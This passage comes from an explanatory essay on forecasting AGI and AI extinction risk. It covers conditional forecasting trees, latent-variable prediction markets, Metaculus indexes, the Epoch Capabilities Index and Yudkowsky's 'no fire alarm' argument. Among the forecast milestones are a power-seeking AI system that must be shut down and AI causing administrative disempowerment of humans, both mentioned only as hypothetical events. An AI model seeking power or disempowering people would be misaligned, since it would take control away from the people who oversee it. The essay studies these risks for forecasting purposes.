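| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | 0.37 | 0.8 | 14.71 | 1.5 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test bet (platform, 2030) | 0.27 | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Human–machine intelligence parity (platform, 2040) | 0.14 | 1.0 | 4.19 | 1.4 |

The Turing test bet did poorly with both groups. Superforecasters gave the computer a 43% chance of passing, so they were unsure of the result, but a pass would hardly have changed their view of extinction risk. The ninefold advantage is based only on the superforecasters' views. Experts rated the platform question on human–machine parity third of the 13 they saw, above most of the questions from the interviews.

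The interviews also covered subjects that platforms had largely neglected. Harm from AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on the study's questions but 7% of those on platform questions. For alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, the figures were 20% and 12%. One researcher compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with existing questions and judged that platforms had fully or mostly covered only two.

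The two groups may have understood some questions differently. The experts saw having no aligned AGI by 2070 as a sign of greater danger, but it made the superforecasters less worried on average, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. The milestone covers both unaligned AGI and no AGI, so a single conditional probability has to average over the two cases.

Administrative disempowerment raised a similar puzzle. A reader commenting on the study's summary asked why experts thought extinction more likely after such a warning, when it might lead governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In the institute's separate adversarial collaboration on AI risk, a similar group expected incidents that killed many people to lower the risk.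 The highest-scoring question in the table avoids some of this difficulty because its criteria include a failed response. But this requirement also makes a Yes less likely, and superforecasters put the chance at only 6%.

Most of these ratings cover one milestone at a time. To build a chain, seven superforecasters worked through four questions together: administrative disempowerment, the million deaths, the power-seeking shutdown, and whether pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be feasible to make. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and each combination needs its own probability and its own forecast of extinction. The group's average forecast of extinction was 0.94%, which would rise to about 10% if all four questions resolved to Yes and fall to about 0.3% if none did. Each added milestone doubles the number of combinations, so ten milestones would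 require 1,024. This is a practical reason to keep chains short, even though a short chain leaves out more of the ways the target event could happen.

The starting figure of 0.94% was almost four times the 0.25% in the main survey, because two of the seven had raised their forecasts in the meantime, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds.

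### How far one answer can move the average

Administrative disempowerment has an average relative risk of 13.4 among the eight superforecasters, but almost all of it comes from one person. This respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance and thought it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, a relative risk of 100. The average among the other seven was about 1. Three of them wouldn't have changed their forecast, and one would have lowered it.

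The same person accounts for most of the 3.55% score. Their three numbers give a score of 25% of the maximum, while the others average about 0.5%. The million-deaths question also ranks first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is possible, but a sample of eight people is too small to show how large the faction is.

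The overall comparison with platform questions seems more reliable than the ranking. Without the 25% answer, the study's 2030 questions would still average about 0.8% of the maximum, compared with about 0.12% for platform questions with similar dates. But none of the differences between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

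The study's questions also had an advantage in the comparison, because researchers had picked most of them from a pool of 75 for their apparent value but picked the platform questions for popularity. The advantage may have been small, because the one-minute screening worked badly for the 2030 questions. The correlation between superforecasters' quick and careful ratings of these was 0.03. Everyone gave a question about revenue from deep learning a score of zero in the quick round, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, one of the two picked at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the 62 study questions that never received a careful rating could well have beaten those that did.

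The small size of the scores may be more discouraging than their noisiness for anyone hoping for early signs. Experts expected the average 2030 question to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. Ten early questions wouldn't necessarily remove ten times as much, because their answers would overlap. These figures suggest that the concerned experts expected most of their disagreement with the sceptics to remain at the start of the 2030s.

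These scores measure what people expect to learn. A forecaster with a mistaken idea of how AI might cause extinction could give a high score to an irrelevant event, and nothing in the method would correct it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. They suggest asking the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. This would show whether people change their minds by as much as they predicted, but not whether those changes are justified.

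### Conditional forecasts as parts of a model

Another argument for conditional trees doesn't depend on picking the best milestones. Molly Hickman, a co-author of the study, makes it in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, which describes work with Rajashree Agrawal. Experts on a subject often know more than forecasters but are worse at expressing what they know as probabilities. Hickman compares them to farmers, who understand crops better than traders do but don't seem to be better at trading crop futures. She proposes treating each conditional forecast as a parameter, or adjustable number, in the expert's model of the world, so that the expert can express the model one number at a time.

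In her example, someone gives a target event a 10% chance without much thought. They then consider a related event, estimating how likely it is and how likely the target would be with and without it. These three estimates imply a 13% chance for the target. The person now has a better idea of what they believe, even though nothing has happened in the world. They can break down the related event in the same way, and others can see which estimate they disagree with.

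This assumes that people divide up the world in similar ways, which Hickman doubts. One person may see two questions as almost the same because both depend on whether institutions are competent, while another may see them as separate because governments handle some crises well and others badly. Giving both people the same tree hides this difference. She suggests that each fill in the other's tree and discuss where they get stuck.

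Hickman and Agrawal also treat inconsistency differently from the main study. If considering a milestone changes someone's forecast of the target, their formula counts that change as part of the milestone's value. This can give odd results. Suppose a person starts at 10%, thinks about a milestone, and concludes that the target has a 20% chance whether or not the milestone happens. The milestone's answer is now worthless to them, but the formula still gives it 0.064 bits, the same as the useful question in the worked example. The score shows that thinking about the question was helpful, which is a different matter from whether anyone should wait for the answer. (The published code also uses base-10 logarithms while labelling the result as bits, so its figures are too small by a factor of about 3.3. This doesn't affect rankings.)

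### The same questions in public

Putting the questions on public platforms is a cheap way to gather forecasts from more than eight people. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series that opened the day the study came out, includes the extinction question, four of the best indicators, and four conditional pairs linking them. It runs until July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suspected that complicated, technical questions might attract fewer forecasters because they are less fun to answer.

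Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* uses lightly edited versions of four of the study's questions. In May 2026 its prices for the probability of extinction were:

| Milestone | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe with an insufficient response, before 2050 | 66% | 4% |
| Power-seeking AI system shut down, before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Administrative disempowerment, before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
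| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

The first three milestones appear much more informative here than the revenue question, and the catastrophe question has the widest gap, which broadly matches the superforecasters' ratings. However, the prices don't fit together as probabilities. A person's overall forecast of extinction has to lie between their two conditional forecasts for each milestone. The power-seeking prices imply an overall forecast of at least 13%, and the revenue prices imply one of at most 13%. Both can hold only if the forecast is exactly 13% and the forecaster is certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no developer will shut down a power-seeking system before 2050. Hardly anyone believes both, so these eight prices can't describe one reasonable person's view. Conditional markets also pay out in a way that can make prices differ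 from beliefs.

### Automating the work

The study needed 24 interviews, a team of question writers and many hours of forecasting. McCaslin and colleagues consider this labour the method's main limitation. They recommend shorter trees with only one or two finished questions from each interview, and suggest that language models could do some of the writing and screening.

Writing questions has since become much less work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, search the web, and draft questions. Other agents reject drafts that are ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. The system produced 14,073 drafts and kept 1,499. After an expert checked 100 of these, the researchers estimated that about 4% of the full set would have to be annulled,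 compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The automated resolver got about 5% of the answers wrong.

All of those questions were due to resolve within about three months, and most concerned current affairs. Criteria are easier to write for whether a regulator will approve a drug by December than for whether an AI system will have sought power by 2050, so the low annulment rate may not apply to AGI milestones. Bosse and colleagues leave conditional questions to future work.

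They did test whether breaking a question into parts helps. For 500 of the questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and a model researched and forecast each one before another model made the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. This is encouraging for decomposition, but the extra research took place two days later and gave the forecasting model more information, so the subquestions may not account for all of the improvement.

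Choosing informative questions is harder to automate than writing clear ones. Dai and colleagues tested this ability by asking language models for *cruxes*, questions whose answers should change a forecast. They took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had eight models write one crux for each that would resolve within a given 30-day period. An AI resolver then determined when each answer became known, and they compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after that time. Unlike the ratings in the conditional trees study, these scores depend on how far the market price moved.

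The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment in the same period would have scored 0.007 bits, because other news is always moving prices. Picking the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models were significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated strongly with general capability (0.90), so newer models may well do better.

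Small differences in wording had a large effect on a crux's score. For a market on the return of jewels stolen from the Louvre, Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux also required police to charge a suspect. The charges came four days after the arrests, when traders had already reacted, so that crux scored 0.002 bits. A milestone for AGI could fail in the same way if its criteria require official confirmation of something everyone already knows.

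Simply asking a model which facts its own forecast depends on may not work. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name these facts, or cruxes, in advance. The study had models forecast each of 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions many times, and looked for factual points on which the forecasts disagreed. It then compared these points with the cruxes a model had named beforehand. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the cruxes had been shuffled between them at random. For a question on an airline's bankruptcy, for example, a model might name the company's cash reserves. If all its forecasts then agree about the cash, they must differ for another reason, such as how much weight each gives to a rival's recent collapse.

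The basketball results are more informative than the Metaculus results, because the model that named the cruxes had read all the scouting reports its forecasts would use. On Metaculus, it saw only the question, while the forecasts could draw on web searches. Reber and colleagues also use "crux" more narrowly than Dai and colleagues do, excluding any fact that every forecast takes for granted, even if learning it was false would overturn them all. Reber and colleagues recommend generating many forecasts and comparing them in pairs, which costs more than asking once but much less than paying a panel of experts.

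People may not be much better at this. In a small contest at a forecasting conference in 2023, participants wrote cruxes for questions such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. Others rated these alongside cruxes from a version of GPT-3.5 that Hickman and Agrawal had trained for the task, without knowing which were which. On average, the model's cruxes scored higher. But these were again ratings of what people expected to learn. Dai and colleagues could check actual changes in belief because their questions had busy markets and resolved within months. Questions about AGI or extinction can't be checked this way for decades, so drafting cruxes faster hasn't sped up the slowest part of the work since 2024, which is deciding how much each milestone should count.

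## The view that the event is a hidden quantity behind many indicators

The conditional trees study could put a number on each milestone because its chain ended in a well-defined event, human extinction. AGI is not defined well enough for forecasters to condition on it in the same way. One response is to treat AGI as a *latent variable*, a quantity that can't be observed directly but can be inferred from several indicators that depend on it. A page on Manifold gives the example of ageing, which no instrument measures directly but which has signs such as grey hair and weak muscles.

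In 2023 tailcalled, a writer on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed building prediction markets this way. *Latent variables for prediction markets* considers when AI will code better than people, and imagines four separate markets on imperfect signs of it:

- AI beats the best humans on a particular programming benchmark.
- AI beats the best humans in a programming competition.
- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes a blog post declaring that AI now codes better than a human.
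- The number of human software engineers falls by half, according to some tracker.

Each sign can mislead for a different reason. The benchmark may be easier than it looked, the blogger may be wrong, and the number of engineers may fall because the job has changed.

### What separate prices leave out

Suppose the four markets give average dates five years apart, with decades of uncertainty around each. If whatever delays one sign delays them all equally, the signs will arrive exactly five years apart. If the delays are unrelated, the signs could arrive in almost any order, because five years is small compared with the uncertainty about each date. The market prices could be the same in both cases, because separate markets don't measure how correlated the signs are.

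Suppose two signs each have a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Seeing the first raises the chance of the second to 100% if they always happen together, but leaves it at 50% if they are independent. The market price of each sign starts at 50% in both cases.

The more strongly the signs are correlated, the more an early success on one should raise forecasts for the others. If the correlation is high, tailcalled argues, a benchmark win is a "fire alarm" for practical changes soon to follow. This use of the phrase is looser than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require common knowledge. If the correlation is low, the signs may be badly chosen, or "coding better than people" may not be a single ability. tailcalled expects a correlation somewhere in between, because all four signs depend on how hard programming is for AI and how much money goes into it, but each also has its own uncertainties.

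### Connecting the signs

A market could ask for the probability of every combination of signs, but there would soon be too many, as with the milestones in a conditional tree. A latent-variable model needs far fewer numbers because it assumes that the signs are related only through the hidden quantity. Once that quantity, y, is fixed, the signs are independent, and the probability of any set of answers is

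P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∫ P(y) × P(X₁|y) × … × P(Xₙ|y) dy

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the answers for the n signs. The integral averages over every possible value of y, giving more weight to more likely values. If y has only a few possible values, a sum replaces the integral. With two values and ten signs, traders have to set only 21 numbers, one for the probability of the first value and two for each sign.

Those few values can be scenarios. Statisticians call this approach latent class analysis. Traders might name rapid self-improvement, slow progress and no AGI, give each scenario a probability, and estimate how likely each sign is in each scenario. Many people already think about the future like this. But somebody has to choose the list, and a trader who expects a war to end in stalemate has no good option if the list includes only victory for one side or the other. The market would become cluttered if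 everyone could add scenarios, and traders couldn't pool what they know if they each kept their scenarios private.

The alternative is a continuous scale, which tailcalled borrows from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. The chance of each sign rises along the scale in an S-shaped curve:

P(Xᵢ = yes|y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢy + bᵢ))

The number bᵢ reflects how easily the sign occurs, and aᵢ reflects how sharply its probability rises with y. A sign whose aᵢ is close to zero provides almost no information about y. The demonstration by tailcalled used this version because many things vary by degree, though tailcalled soon began to prefer scenarios.

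Either version needs at least three indicators. With two yes-or-no indicators, a two-state model has five parameters to estimate, but the probabilities of the possible answers supply only three independent values, so many different hidden quantities fit equally well. With three indicators, there are seven parameters and seven independent values. tailcalled recommends using more than the minimum, because the "true value" of a quantity based on only a few indicators is largely a matter of opinion.

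### An example with two states

Suppose AI either codes better than people or doesn't, and a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that it does. The table uses made-up probabilities for three of the signs and leaves out the blog post. Its last column shows the forecast after each sign arrives.

| Sign | Chance if AI codes better | Chance if it doesn't | Forecast after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
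| Benchmark win | 95% | 50% | 56% |
| Competition win | 90% | 30% | 79% |
| Engineer numbers halve | 40% | 5% | 97% |

The first step is

0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.38 / 0.68 = 56%.

The 56% is then the starting forecast for the update on the competition, and the 79% is the starting forecast for the update on engineer numbers. A halving of engineer jobs is the strongest sign because it is eight times as likely if AI codes better than people as if it doesn't, whereas a benchmark win is less than twice as likely. If the first two signs happen and the halving doesn't, the forecast drops only from 79% to 71%, since even excellent AI programmers usually wouldn't halve the number of jobs.

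These numbers also show how well early signs warn of later ones. Before any news, the chance that the number of engineers will halve is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 19%. After the benchmark and competition wins, it rises to 33%. An engineer would want to know that, but it is a weak warning because the number still probably won't halve.

### Placing and scoring a bet

Traders can bet on the hidden quantity or on its link to a sign. A researcher who has found a better way to train coding models can raise the 40% forecast without knowing anything about the job market. Somebody who knows that the benchmark's answers have leaked can leave the forecast at 40% and raise the chance of a benchmark win without superior ability, say from 50% to 80%. A win would then lift the forecast to only 44%.

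Nobody ever has to rule on whether AI codes better than people. When all the signs have resolved, a trader who changed the market's numbers receives

log P(answers|new numbers) − log P(answers|old numbers)

where the answers are the results for every sign. The trader profits if the change made what actually happened look more likely. Suppose someone raises the 40% in the example to 60%. With natural logarithms, they gain 0.39 if all three signs happen and lose 0.40 if none does. If AI wins both contests but engineer numbers don't halve, they gain 0.23.

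### When signs share a cause

The forecast reached 97% because the calculation treated each sign as independent evidence. That is correct only if the hidden quantity is the only thing connecting them. But a developer might train heavily on short puzzles like those in both the benchmark and the competition, and succeed at both with a system that can't maintain a large program. Executives might read about these successes and cut engineering jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon.

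Suppose these things happen in some of the cases where AI doesn't code better than people. In those cases, a competition win now comes only after a benchmark win, so a benchmark win raises its chance from 30% to 60%. The chance of halving is 15% after both wins and below 1% otherwise. Each sign on its own is as reliable as before, because the three signs still occur in 50%, 30% and 5% of the cases where AI doesn't code better. But the forecast after two signs is now 66% instead of 79%, and after three it is 84% instead of 97%, which leaves about five times as much doubt.

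tailcalled proposes measuring a market's signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how much the number of Yes answers changes with the hidden quantity to how much it varies by chance. This ratio grows roughly with the square root of the number of indicators, so four times as many similar indicators would roughly double it. The calculation assumes that the indicators' errors are independent, so adding more doesn't necessarily help. For example, if the same training trick raises scores on ten benchmarks, their errors won't cancel out.

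A second hidden quantity could represent the shared cause. In a market on a war, for example, one quantity might represent who is winning and another how far the fighting will escalate. tailcalled likes this idea but doesn't know of a good way to let ordinary traders bet on several hidden quantities at once.

### What the hidden quantity means

One reader of the proposal doubted that such a simple model would add much to ordinary markets, including conditional ones. The reader argued that real situations involve too many signs with too many connections between them, so most of the useful information would come from people betting directly on the hidden quantity. tailcalled conceded that a set of conditional markets would probably work better for calculating an event's probability from its signs, but the purpose of a latent-variable market is to score people's forecasts of something that has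 no objective definition.

That is an advantage over a conditional market, which needs resolution criteria for both of its events. But the scores depend on links that traders also set. If traders wrongly believe that the number of engineering jobs has little to do with AI's coding ability, someone who correctly forecast that ability will earn little when those jobs disappear.

A market's name doesn't determine what it measures either. In a discussion on Manifold, tailcalled explained that the hidden quantity is whatever the indicators have in common. A market called "AGI" that was based on four exam-style benchmarks would therefore measure what those benchmarks share. Someone might add an indicator closer to what people mean by AGI, such as an AI system holding an office job for a year. If this isn't correlated with the benchmarks, the model will treat it as mostly noise, even though it may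 be the best indicator of the five.

tailcalled would let people add signs while a market is running, so that a question about war between China and Taiwan could adapt if the likely form of attack changed. The same flexibility would let an AGI market drift. As developers beat the old tests and traders add new ones, a forecast made in 2026 and another made in 2030 may be about different things.

### What platforms have built

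No major forecasting platform seems to have adopted latent-variable markets. tailcalled built a demonstration, offered up to $10,000 to help get them implemented, and opened a Manifold market on whether the site would have built-in support by 2025. That market was once at 13%, and Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists tailcalled's markets, shows it as resolved, at 1%. The interface is an obvious obstacle, since traders have to understand how the indicators relate to the hidden quantity, and the design has no neat way to sell a bet. tailcalled has also become less enthusiastic and now doubts the value of collecting forecasts for their own sake.

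Metaculus has come closest, with the indexes it introduced in *Announcing Indexes* (2025). An index addresses a vague question, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, by combining forecasts on related questions into a number between −100 and 100. The index's author decides how much each question counts and whether a Yes raises or lowers the number.

Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* began at a workshop in November 2024. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and wrote three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it arrived. They cut the list to eight questions, and each participant divided ten points among them. The questions about a law requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies and accept outside audits, and about a public list of AI safety incidents, tied for first place. In July 2026 Metaculus listed two other indexes,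 one on how quickly society is adopting AI and one on threats to democracy in the United States.

A Metaculus index is a weighted average, with no model of how its questions are correlated. If eight equally weighted questions are all at 50%, the index will be around zero whether the questions are likely to resolve the same way or split evenly. The workshop participants also wanted questions that were as independent of one another as possible, which is the opposite of what a latent-variable market needs. Independent questions make sense for readiness, because laws and incident reports are parts of being ready and a country can have one without the other. They make less sense for AGI if AGI is a single ability that shows up in many tests.

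### One score from many benchmarks

The latent-variable idea has had more success in measuring AI systems that already exist. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats general capability as the hidden quantity and benchmark scores as its signs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. The score of an AI model m on a benchmark b should be about

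score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The symbol σ stands for the same S-shaped curve that tailcalled used. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score 23%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 88%.

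A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect their tests. This matters because most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Early models all score close to zero, and within a few years the best ones all score close to 100%.

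The fit determines the models' relative positions but not the scale's zero point or unit. Epoch AI sets these by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It rates only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 41 benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the level predicted by the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

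Traders in an AGI market would have to guess how correlated the signs of AGI were, because AGI arrives at most once. Correlations between benchmarks can be measured, because many models have been scored on the same tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Part of this correlation comes from the wide range of models, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

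Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for other patterns in the scores. One component, to which every benchmark contributed positively, accounted for about half the variation. A second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

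The main component has two possible explanations. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or they may have many separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would rise together in both cases, but in the second they would do so because of investment, and a skill that nobody pays for might not improve with the rest. Playing the Atari game in Metaculus' weaker AGI question could be such a skill. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, and the money developers spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

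A single score can also hide differences that matter for a particular milestone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Someone forecasting when AI software engineers will arrive would do better to use the narrower score.

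### What the index can anchor

Forecasters can use the index to say how fast AI is approaching a target only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that it doesn't. The distances come from the assumed curve, under which a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. The essay treats the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem, because other reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture. The larger problem, it argues, is that researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models, so a change in how they do this could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

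Judgments about which model is better depend less on these assumptions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, uses ECI to measure capability gaps. It repeated its tests of two hypotheses with a competing index and found effects in the same direction, but could do this for only 55% of the papers it covered.

Ho and colleagues make the scale more concrete by relating it to the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Extending the trend in capability gave a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but both depend on scores from sets of test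 tasks. The essay on the y-axis suggests that the acceleration both showed in 2024 may come from a shared flaw in measurement, in which case neither confirms the other.

Forecasters can use the index to settle a precise question, such as whether any model will score 200 before 2030, if they specify which version counts. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly even when its own results haven't. Epoch AI may also eventually revise the two reference points. Developers can also raise a model's score by training for popular benchmarks.

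No score on the index corresponds to AGI, and Epoch warns that the numbers mean nothing in isolation. Adding human test-takers would not give a clear threshold, because people have a different pattern of strengths from models. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles that many models have found hard, but score close to chance on advanced science questions that models answer well. Any single score for "human level" would therefore wrongly predict either that people do worse than those models on the puzzles or that they do better on the science questions.

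## The view that no milestone will serve as a fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event that makes it clear to everyone that AGI is near before it exists. He was answering people who thought it was too early to work on AI alignment and planned to start when AGI was closer, which assumed that some sign would make it clear to everyone when that time had come.

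### Smoke and alarms

The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in a questionnaire while smoke gradually entered the room. Of those sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in three of eight groups, or 38%. Of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

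If each person in a group of three had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke whatever the others did, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), so the actual result for these groups is more surprising than it looks.

Yudkowsky attributes this to *pluralistic ignorance*. Nobody wants to look panicky, so people act calm while watching how others react, and each mistakes the others' act for real calm. His earlier essay *Bystander Apathy* gives a second cause, diffusion of responsibility, where everyone hopes somebody else will act first and bear the burden.

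The 2017 essay then compares smoke with a fire alarm. Yudkowsky couldn't remember an alarm that had signaled a real fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that everyone else hears it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. If smoke meant a fire one time in five and an alarm only one time in fifty, people who cared only about the evidence would be more likely to leave when they saw smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people are actually more likely to leave when they hear an alarm, which suggests that embarrassment keeps them from leaving when they see smoke.

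### Two separate claims

Yudkowsky claims that no sign short of AGI itself will show whether AGI is ten, five or two years away. He also claims that no sign will make it common knowledge that people can act on the danger from AGI without embarrassment.

Evidence that AGI is near and widespread alarm about it could each occur without the other. Unpublished results might convince a researcher that AGI is two years away while most of her field still thinks the idea is silly. Yudkowsky mentions that a Hollywood film might start a general panic about AI at a time unrelated to real progress.

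He allows that opinion may shift. Near the end, he writes, the signs might become blatant enough for people to say that AGI is 10 or 15 years away without losing face. But he expects others to keep objecting that nobody knows how to build it.

### Why the signs are hard to read

Yudkowsky's first reason is that inventors have misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People who had said "fifty years" much earlier were sometimes right. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels much the same fifty years before the breakthrough as two years before. These examples show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can miss it, but they don't show how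 often experts get no warning, since that would require counting the forecasts that turned out well too.

He also argues that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Fermi knew three months before his reactor ran that it was coming. A physicist outside the project could have still believed it was decades away while it was running in a squash court in Chicago. One reader of the essay replied that seeing no trace of an advanced secret project is still weak evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the leading laboratories reveal.

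Researchers' own sense of difficulty isn't a good warning sign either. Yudkowsky says that prominent scientists give three reasons for thinking AGI is far off: they don't know how to build it, getting current systems to work is exhausting, and those systems still do stupid things. He thinks they would sound the alarm only when these reasons stopped applying, which would be too late. People at the frontier work on whatever is hard at the time, so their jobs will always feel hard, even though tools improve quickly. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes before one student can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, the most common answer was five years. An AI system that no longer seemed stupid to its makers might already be AGI.

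Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles in Metaculus' weaker AGI question. The best result on these was then between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a new result reached up to 70%. The prediction hadn't failed, but Yudkowsky concluded that people so unsure about two years had little basis for confidence about ten. The silence may have had another cause, since Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present and, as Yudkowsky remarks, might have told his company to do whatever they named.

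The essay also cites a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group of respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, while another gave the same chance for every task within 44 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the respondents had no real model of progress. Readers pointed out that the first group had just given dates for particular occupations, and might have picked a late date for the last question to stay consistent.

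Yudkowsky's last reason is that people don't know how much intelligence a task requires until a machine does it. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. If ten tasks all seem to require general intelligence, but one has a shortcut that nobody has noticed, AI will probably master that one first, and observers will learn more about the task than about AI. He thought this was mostly true of chess, but less so of Go, because the program AlphaGo used more general methods.

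### How much one milestone can say

The evidential claim is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within five years a 20% chance. They also think that a certain milestone will occur this year in 90% of the possible futures where AGI arrives within five years, and in 60% of the others. If the milestone occurs, the forecast becomes

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 = 27%.

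The milestone is only 1.5 times as likely to occur if AGI is near as if it is further away. This *likelihood ratio* determines how far the forecast moves. Raising the forecast from 20% to 90% would require a ratio of 36, so the milestone could occur in only 2.5% of the futures where AGI is further away. It is hard to find a milestone that almost never occurs unless AGI is near, and harder to identify one in advance.

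The same milestone would be more useful if it did not occur, because the forecast would then fall from 20% to 0.02 / 0.34, or about 6%. A milestone that makes a poor alarm can therefore still be a reason for less concern when it doesn't happen.

This example also connects the evidential claim to the social one. Another forecaster might agree with everything except the 60%, and think that the milestone would occur in only 20% of the futures where AGI is further away. Seeing it would raise this person's forecast to 0.18 / 0.34 = 53%. Both forecasters started at 20%, but their forecasts would now differ because they disagree about what the milestone means, as in the earlier software-project example. History can't settle this disagreement because, as Yudkowsky says, someone would need to watch a thousand Earths develop AI to learn how reliably a milestone comes before AGI.

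A reader of the essay offered a comparison with rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of rolls remaining is 20 at the start, 20 after 50 failed rolls, and 20 just before the roll that succeeds. The forecaster knows that this last estimate will be far too high, but has no way to correct it and hasn't made a mistake.

If each roll of a 20-sided die stands for a year, the chance of a 1 within the next ten years is always 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A 40% chance of AGI within ten years would be a good reason to prepare, even though that chance never rises beforehand as a warning.

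The comparison leaves out progress, however. If the game ended only after three 1s, the expected wait would start at 60 rolls, then fall to 40 after the first 1 and 20 after the second, so each 1 would be an informative milestone. Yudkowsky holds that nobody knows how many 1s AGI requires. Even then, if 1s kept coming up more often than expected, observers should suspect that the die has fewer than 20 sides and shorten their estimates.

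### Grace's reply

In a long reply to the essay, Katja Grace (2021), who helped run the survey, agrees that social pressure often makes people too slow to respond to danger. She doesn't know whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but doubts that people need one or are waiting for one.

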